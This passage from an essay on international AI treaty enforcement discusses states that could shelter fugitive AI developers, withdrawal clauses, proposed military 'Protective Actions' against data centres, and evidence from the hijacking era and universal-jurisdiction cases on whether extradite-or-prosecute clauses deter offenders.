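Parties would have more options if C were breaking an existing rule by hosting the work. They could then take *countermeasures*, acts that would normally be illegal but are allowed in response to another state's breach. The most promising rule is the duty not to let one's territory cause serious harm to other states. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. The court said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

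Courts have since applied a similar duty to pollution. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that customary law requires all states to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. This is an encouraging precedent for AI, since greenhouse gases also come from many sources and put everyone at risk. States must exercise due diligence, which means taking the measures one could reasonably expect of a government in their position, but they do not have to guarantee that no harm occurs.

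*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because of the risk of human extinction. It relies first on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against a serious or irreversible danger. The paper treats this as a general principle of international law and combines it with states' duty to protect the right to life. On this view, C would have to act even if nobody could say how likely a catastrophe was.

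Druzin and colleagues acknowledge one weak point in the argument, which is that lawyers still debate what the precautionary principle requires. Another is how widely experts must agree before the duty applies. The judges who wrote the climate opinion could rely on decades of scientific reports that governments had formally approved. There is no comparable agreement that training a model above 10^24 FLOP endangers other countries, and Druzin and colleagues accept that experts do not agree on the probability of extinction. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm also cover only activities that risk harm through their physical consequences, and a chemical plant fits that description better than a training run does.

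Even if a general duty exists, it only requires C to take reasonable precautions, not to extradite or prosecute anyone. C could probably meet it by licensing the laboratory and requiring safety tests. The duty would matter most in an extreme case, such as if C's government knew that a system had already broken into hospitals abroad and let the developers continue. Other states could then fairly say that C had broken the law. But only the states that C had harmed could clearly take countermeasures, because the law is unsettled on whether other states may do so too.

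### Becoming a haven by withdrawing

A state can also become a haven by leaving the treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording it takes from arms-control treaties. The party must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, prove that it will not be able to develop dangerous systems after it leaves. This involves giving up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or making them permanently inoperable.

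Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a notice period of only four months. Finke considers a case in which a state outside the treaty suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up with the parties. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the outsider might overtake the parties before a longer notice period ended. Four months would be shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

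Finke's proposal is meant to let parties leave a failing treaty, while Scher and colleagues' is meant to stop them from keeping their chips when they leave. Twelve months is better for closing havens, because dismantling data centres takes time and a haven that leaves quickly may keep all its hardware. However, a government determined to leave would probably not wait for either period to end.

North Korea is the usual example. In 1993 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, but suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it declared that it needed to give only one more day's notice. Other states have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid, and the UN does not recognise it, as Finke notes. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council responded with sanctions, which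 did not end the programme.

Even without a withdrawal clause, states could sometimes leave the treaty. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal if, for example, the parties intended to permit it. A state may also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke suggests that one likely example is a non-party gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the parties. One successful haven could therefore give every party an argument for leaving.

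Withdrawing from a treaty does not normally release a state from legal obligations that arose while the treaty applied to it, which is the main issue for fugitives. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes this explicit for investigations that began before a member left. The Philippines left the court in March 2019, after the court's prosecutors started to examine killings in the country's war on drugs. In March 2025 police in Manila arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte on the court's warrant, for killings allegedly committed before the exit, and sent him to The Hague. Duterte's falling-out with his successor helped a great deal in bringing about the arrest.

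An AI treaty should contain a similar rule, because otherwise a founder could persuade a friendly government to give notice and wait. It also needs rules about complicity and about when sanctions begin. A drafter could combine them as follows:

1. **Complicity.** If the treaty's inspectors find credible evidence that a party's government ordered or knowingly supported a covered offence, the party may not meet its duty through its own prosecutors. It shall surrender the suspect to another party with jurisdiction or to a hybrid court.
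2. **Finding.** If a party misses a deadline for extradition or submission, the other parties shall decide within 30 days whether it is sheltering the suspect. The party concerned has no vote, and no single party has a veto.
3. **Supply.** While a finding stands, the other parties shall not sell AI chips to that party or rent them to its developers. They may apply the same measure to a non-party that hosts prohibited work.
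4. **Release.** The measures end when the state surrenders the suspect, submits the case to its prosecutors where the treaty allows that, or stops the work it hosts, as the finding requires. They lapse after a year unless the parties renew them.
5. **Withdrawal.** A party that withdraws keeps its duties towards anyone suspected of an offence committed before the withdrawal took effect.

The second article departs from the draft by Scher and colleagues. Under that draft, the Executive Council takes most decisions by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against themselves or a friendly state. Neither is likely to give up that power willingly. The fourth article draws on the case of Libya, which surrendered its suspects once it knew exactly what would end the sanctions.

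### Protective Actions

Scher and colleagues think all of this might fail. Their draft therefore lets any party take "Protective Actions" against a state or private group if there is credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence or about to start. These can include cyberattacks on the project, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. The target can be a party, a state that has withdrawn or one that never joined.

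The draft describes this as a last resort. Except in emergencies, states should first try trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state taking it must publicly explain its purpose and what would end it. That state may not annex territory or try to change the target state's government. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

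Scher and colleagues defend stating this openly, though most treaties would not. They argue that a clear threat deters better than a vague one, and that written conditions make abuse less likely. States would act in their own defence anyway, as they have before. The United States and Israel reportedly sabotaged Iran's centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm and bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

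Those examples show that states sometimes use force this way, but not that the law allows it. The UN Charter prohibits force between states except when the Security Council authorises it or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack. Many governments accept that a state may act just before an attack begins. They trace this view to an American formula of the 1840s, which required the need for self-defence to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Far fewer accept force against a danger that might develop later. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 because of what Iraq might build with it, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

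The best reply is that waiting for an obvious attack makes no sense if a superintelligent system could leave nobody able to respond. Some governments think the last realistic chance to act should count as much as the time remaining. But this reply depends on knowing that a particular project is close to superintelligence, which the draft does not require. The draft instead presumes that unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence. A company that secretly trained a harmless translation model at twice the limit would meet that part of the test for a strike, and only the requirements of necessity and proportionality would protect it.

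The parties also cannot give up C's rights by agreeing among themselves. If they promise not to treat an attack on C as aggression, that promise does not bind C, and the Charter prevails over their treaty as it prevailed over the Montreal Convention in Libya's case. It is less clear whether the parties can consent to force against themselves. The African Union's founding treaty gives the union a right to intervene in a member state over genocide and similar crimes, but lawyers still argue about whether it can do so without the Security Council's authorization.

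Private developers acting without the involvement of C's government pose a further difficulty. Some states claim that they may use force against a dangerous group abroad if the host state is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. Terranova (2023) examined this doctrine for attacks in which such groups use AI, and suggested dropping the word "unable". That would protect a haven that is willing to act but lacks the capacity. The parties should help such a state instead of attacking it.

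Force would also make it harder to prosecute the people responsible. A strike on a data centre could destroy the logs needed to prove how much computation a run used, and a government is unlikely to extradite anyone to a country that has just bombed it. Drafters can leave Protective Actions out of the treaty without weakening any state's existing right to self-defence, which the Charter preserves regardless. Including them would probably lead some states to stay out of the treaty, and each of those states could become a haven.

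## Measuring whether such clauses close havens

A treaty that leaves out military force has to rely more on its extradite-or-prosecute clause, and governments have used such clauses long enough for researchers to study whether they work. Hijacking provides the best evidence because nearly every attempt left a dated public record, the number of attempts rose and fell sharply, and for several years most American hijackers wanted to reach the same haven, Cuba.

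### The end of the American hijacking wave

Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, counted eight hijackings of American airliners between 1961 and 1967, including failed attempts, and 124 over the next five years. The number then fell to one in 1973 and totaled ten over the following three years.

Three measures took effect within about six weeks at the start of 1973. From 5 January, airlines had to screen all passengers and hand luggage for weapons. From 5 February, local police officers had to stand at every passenger checkpoint. The United States and Cuba also agreed, through Sweden, to treat hijacking as a crime and either return hijackers or try them. Landes dates the agreement to 15 February, while Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, give 3 February.

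The agreement worked like an extradite-or-prosecute clause between two governments without diplomatic relations. Cuba had its own reason to want the agreement, since people were also seizing aircraft and boats to leave the island.

### How much the agreement contributed

Landes used data up to 1972 to predict how many hijackings would have followed if airlines had not introduced screening and the chance of arrest had stayed at its 1972 level of 81%. He predicted 41 to 60 more hijackings than the 11 that occurred, although the article's summary gives an upper figure of 67.

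Landes credited about 55% of this reduction to screening, which stopped armed people before they boarded. The rest came from a higher chance of arrest during or after a hijacking. The agreement could have contributed only to this second effect, and mainly for hijackers heading to Cuba, who made up 25% of the total in 1972. If that share had continued, the agreement would account for roughly 0.45 × 0.25, or 11%, of the reduction, which is five to seven hijackings in nearly four years. The agreement may still have been good value, because an agreement costs very little, while Landes estimated that screening cost $3.24 million to $9.25 million per hijacking prevented.

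The fall in hijackings could also have happened because a fad ended. Landes tested this by using hijackings in other countries as a measure of the fad. Halving those foreign hijackings in the peak years would have meant 15% to 19% fewer American ones, whereas raising the chance of arrest to 80%, from its average of 45%, would have meant 55% to 63% fewer. This is encouraging for extradite-or-prosecute clauses in general, since their main purpose is to raise the chance of arrest.

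### Cuba's own law

Cuba had become a less attractive haven well before the agreement. In 1969, 96% of American hijackers tried to go there. The share fell to 73% in 1970, 64% in 1971 and 25% in 1972. Landes linked the decline to news of how Cuba treated hijackers, some of it from people who had gone home voluntarily.

Cuba also made hijacking a crime in October 1970. Dugan and colleagues could test this law's effect separately because the next major measure came more than a year later. They analysed 826 hijacking attempts worldwide up to 1985 with a hazard model. This kind of model estimates how soon another attempt will follow, given the policies in force and what happened in recent attempts. The table converts their results into changes in the rate of new attempts.

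| Attempts | After Cuba's 1970 law | After the 1973 measures |
|---|---|---|
| On flights from US airports | 39% lower | 80% lower |
| On flights from other countries | No clear change | 48% lower |
| To divert an aircraft to Cuba | 34% lower | 62% lower |
| By terrorists | No clear change | No clear change |
| By everyone else | No clear change | 63% lower |

The 1970 law reduced hijackings to Cuba and hijackings from the United States, where most of the flights hijacked to Cuba began, but it made no clear difference elsewhere. One would expect this pattern if the law itself was responsible.

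The estimated chance that an attempt to reach Cuba would succeed also fell, from 86% to 50%. Dugan and colleagues counted a hijacking as successful if the hijackers reached their destination and the authorities did not immediately arrest them, so Cuban arrests at the airport would have lowered the figure directly.

Their theory assumes that people go ahead when the chance of success times the benefit exceeds the chance of failure times the cost. With an 86% chance of success, the benefit to a hijacker had to be only about 16% of the cost of failure. With a 50% chance, it had to about equal the cost. Real hijackers did not do this calculation, and many were mentally ill, but it shows how much a haven can change incentives by arresting new arrivals.

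The three measures of 1973 came too close together for Dugan and colleagues to separate their effects, so their study cannot show how much of the 62% fall in Cuba-bound attempts was due to the agreement. Oddly, the study also found that after a January 1972 order on tighter screening, which applied only to American airports, the rate of attempts fell only in other countries. Some of the other apparent effects may also come from events the model left out.

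Later events suggest the agreement deserves a little more credit. In October 1976, after a bomb destroyed a Cuban airliner, Cuba gave notice that it would end the agreement. Screening with metal detectors continued, but it was not enough to stop people who expected a safe haven, and hijackings of flights from US airports rose again, to 20 in 1980 and 21 in 1983 by Dugan and colleagues' count. Many of the 1980 hijackers were Cuban refugees who wanted to go home, and the wave subsided after Cuba sent two of them back to the United States that September.

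### Testing treaties directly

In *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (1990), Enders, Sandler and Cauley tested whether the number of terrorist incidents between 1968 and 1988 changed when new measures began. They found that international agreements had no discernible effect, and noted that governments have incentives to break them.

One of the agreements they tested was the convention on attacks against diplomats, which took effect in 1977 and contains the Hague formula. The result is therefore the closest thing to a direct test of an extradite-or-prosecute clause, and it is discouraging. But the method tests for a change at a particular date, and a treaty gains parties over many years, so it could easily miss a gradual effect.

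Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) reviewed this research in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* and reported that, in the study by Enders and colleagues, UN resolutions against hijacking appeared to work only alongside metal detectors. Neither Landes nor Dugan and colleagues tested the 1970 hijacking convention on its own.

The evidence on punishment is mixed. Landes concluded that longer sentences reduced hijackings, but Lum and colleagues saw no discernible effect in the analysis that accounted for foreign hijackings. Terrorists may also respond less than other hijackers. Dugan and colleagues found no clear effect of the 1973 measures on terrorists, but they had only 123 terrorist cases, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

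Some terrorists responded to airport security by changing their methods. Enders and colleagues found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased other kinds of hostage-taking. When Lum and colleagues combined the available estimates, airport security was associated with about six fewer hijackings and about seven more attacks of other kinds per period (usually three months). They warned against relying on these averages, which mix different periods and types of attack. AI developers could make a similar switch, for example by replacing one large training run with several that stay under the limit.

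This evidence is thin. Lum and colleagues found more than 20,000 publications on terrorism, but only seven were suitable for their analysis. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that assesses crime policies, their review covers no airport measures introduced since 2001.

### Prosecutions for torture and other international crimes

For torture and other international crimes, researchers have counted cases but have no comparable test of whether the clauses prevent the crimes. The fullest recent count is TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2026*, which covers cases of genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, torture and enforced disappearance that courts pursued outside the country where the crimes happened. It lists at least 338 suspects in 2025, accused of crimes in 35 countries.

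FIDH's *Universal jurisdiction annual review* (2025) and ECCHR's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2025* (2025) give figures for the previous year. Both are human rights organisations that work on the project.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with developments | 95 | 86 or 91 |
| Prosecuting countries | 16 | 20 |
| New cases | 36 | 34 |
| Convictions, including on appeal | 27 | 23 |

The 2025 total is uncertain because one partner, TRIAL International, announced 86 and another, FIDH, announced 91. Both announcements said the figures were increasing year by year, but only the number of prosecuting countries rose between 2024 and 2025.

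These figures are a poor measure of extradite-or-prosecute clauses. They include cases where the suspect or victim was a citizen of the prosecuting country, and some of the crimes carry no treaty duty to extradite or prosecute. The review also leaves out complaints that the authorities rejected without an investigation. It therefore cannot show how often a suspect who enters a country with such a duty ends up in court.

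The cases are better evidence of who gets caught. TRIAL International concluded that they had rarely reached senior officials, members of Western or allied armies, or economic and financial figures. But in December 2025 a Paris court convicted Roger Lumbala, a former Congolese minister and rebel leader, of complicity in crimes against humanity. About one in ten of the suspects (35 of 338) were businesspeople or companies. France tried the cement company Lafarge and some of its former executives for financing terrorism in Syria, and a Swedish trial of two oil executives over war crimes in Sudan was still under way. An AI founder would be more like these defendants than like a militia member, and the cases suggest that wealth makes prosecution harder but not impossible.

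War crimes investigations over Ukraine show how much depends on access to suspects. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, many European states opened investigations with political support and well-funded investigators. By the end of 2025, the main results were in Finland, which had convicted a Russian of war crimes committed in 2014, and Lithuania, which had obtained the extradition of a Russian soldier. Many of the other states were mostly collecting testimony from refugees because the suspects were out of reach.

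### What can be counted in cybercrime

The number of parties to the Budapest Convention, 82, is a poor measure of enforcement. A useful measure would be the share of known suspects who are extradited or tried, counting those who never leave a safe country in the total. But a state that refuses extradition and must report the outcome of the case to the requesting state does not have to publish it, and most governments kept no statistics even on requests for evidence when the Cybercrime Convention Committee asked in 2014.

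One REvil member was arrested in Poland, while others stayed in Russia. This contrast fits the idea that suspects are most vulnerable to arrest when they travel, but a handful of cases can only suggest what matters. Counting only successful extraditions would make the system look better than it is, because the count leaves out suspects who stay at home.

### What the successes had in common

In all three fields, enforcement worked when suspects entered a country that was willing to act against them. Hijackers had to land somewhere, and Cuba became willing to act against them. War crimes suspects often came within reach because they had moved to Europe, and hackers because they went abroad on holiday. An AI founder who needs foreign investors is vulnerable in a similar way.

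The country holding the suspect also had little to gain from protecting them. Hijackers brought Cuba few benefits and some trouble. Russia gained from sheltering Edward Snowden, and a state that wants an AI industry would gain from sheltering a leading researcher. This incentive is probably the biggest difference between prohibited AI development and the crimes for which extradite-or-prosecute clauses have worked best.

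Prosecutors also needed evidence, and in hijacking cases the crew and passengers could testify. For international crimes, specialised police units and civil society groups gather much of the evidence, and TRIAL International reported that such groups were involved in at least 70 of more than 150 open cases. For AI training, treaty inspectors would have to find the evidence and keep pressing governments to use it.

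Finally, the threat of trial worked best alongside measures that made the crime harder to commit, as screening did for hijacking. Monitoring chips and checking cloud customers could make prohibited AI training harder, and would also help identify the people responsible.

### A simple model

The chance that a suspect faces trial depends on three probabilities:

**chance of trial = chance of entering a party's territory × chance of arrest after entering × chance that the case goes forward after arrest**

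Suppose a fugitive founder has a 50% chance of entering a state party over ten years, a 60% chance of being arrested after entering, and a 70% chance of being tried after arrest. The overall chance of trial is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, or 21%.

These numbers are only illustrative, but changing them shows which parts of the treaty matter most.

| Situation | Enters a party | Arrest | Case goes forward | Chance of trial |
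|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every country has joined | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 42% |
| Haven, but the founder sometimes travels | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 21% |
| Comfortable haven with chips, staff and money | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 4.2% |
| Haven that lacks some of these | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 17% |
| Comfortable haven, with perfect enforcement by all parties | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

One comfortable haven cuts the chance of trial from 42% to 4.2%, even if every other country has joined. Fugitives choose where to live, so a treaty with 190 parties could fail because of one attractive non-party. Better policing cannot make up for this, because the chance of trial cannot exceed the 10% chance that the founder enters a party's territory.

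The parties should therefore try to make it harder for a founder to stay in the haven. If the founder has to travel for chips, recruits or investment, the cumulative risk of arrest rises with each trip. If border officers catch a wanted person on one trip in ten, the chance of at least one arrest is 19% over two trips and 65% over ten, so the chance of trial rises from about 13% to 46%. A chip embargo can make such trips necessary for a large project, though probably not for a small team.

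A project's staff are another weakness. If it employs 20 people who each have a 4.2% chance of standing trial, and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one stands trial is 1 − 0.958^20, or 58%. That person might testify against the rest. In practice, the first arrest would probably persuade the others to stay at home, so the true figure would be lower.

The number of trials can also be misleading because suspects react to enforcement. Suppose parties improve their border checks and raise the chance of arrest from 60% to 90%, and the founder responds by travelling less, so the chance of entry falls from 50% to 30%. The chance of trial drops from 21% to 19%, although the treaty now restricts the founder more. Keeping the founder away from foreign investors and recruits has some value even without an arrest.

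Deterrence is a harder test for these clauses to meet. Under the rule that Dugan and colleagues used, a developer with a 21% chance of trial would go ahead if success were worth more than 27% of what they would lose by being tried. In the comfortable haven, success would need to be worth only 4% of that loss. An ambitious founder could easily value success above both thresholds, though an ordinary engineer might not.

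### How to judge a future AI clause

The hijacking studies suggest that the drafters of an AI treaty should plan how to evaluate it before it takes effect. If chip monitoring, inspections and the extradite-or-prosecute clause all start on the same day, researchers won't be able to separate their effects, as happened with the measures of early 1973. Countries will probably join at different times, which would help. The treaty's secretariat should record when each country's criminal law, jurisdiction rules and chip controls came into force, since these dates may differ from the ratification date.

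Researchers could then compare destinations. Suppose 40 AI researchers a year move to State F and 40 to State G, neither of which has joined the treaty. State F then joins, and the next year 10 move there and 60 move to G. The clause seems to have kept 30 people away from F, but total departures fell by only 10, from 80 to 70. The other 20 may have chosen G instead, much as some terrorists moved from hijacking to other kinds of hostage-taking.

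Too few developers may also flee to show quickly whether the treaty works. If an average of four wanted developers fled each year before the treaty, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing one or none in a given year even if the treaty had no effect, assuming they decided independently. The chance of seeing no more than three in total over three years would be only about 0.2%.

The following indicators would be more useful than a simple count of trials:

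| Indicator | Good sign | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Known suspects living in non-parties | The number falls | Inspectors may know little about closed countries |
| Time from an alert to custody | Most parties act within a day | Parties may leave out suspects they failed to find |
| Refused extraditions that reach prosecutors by the deadline | Nearly all do | Prosecutors may close the cases without seriously investigating |
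| AI researchers moving to non-parties | Total departures fall | People also move for pay or family reasons |
| Training runs just below the compute limit | No sudden increase | Many such runs are legitimate |
| AI chips in non-parties | The number falls or stays low | Smuggled chips are hard to count |
| Arrests based on false alerts | Very few | Authorities may be slow to admit mistakes |

The secretariat should publish these figures for each country, because an average could hide the one haven that matters. It should also publish the number of suspects whose location is unknown. A year without trials might mean that the ban worked, that every suspect was in a haven, or that inspectors missed the illegal training.
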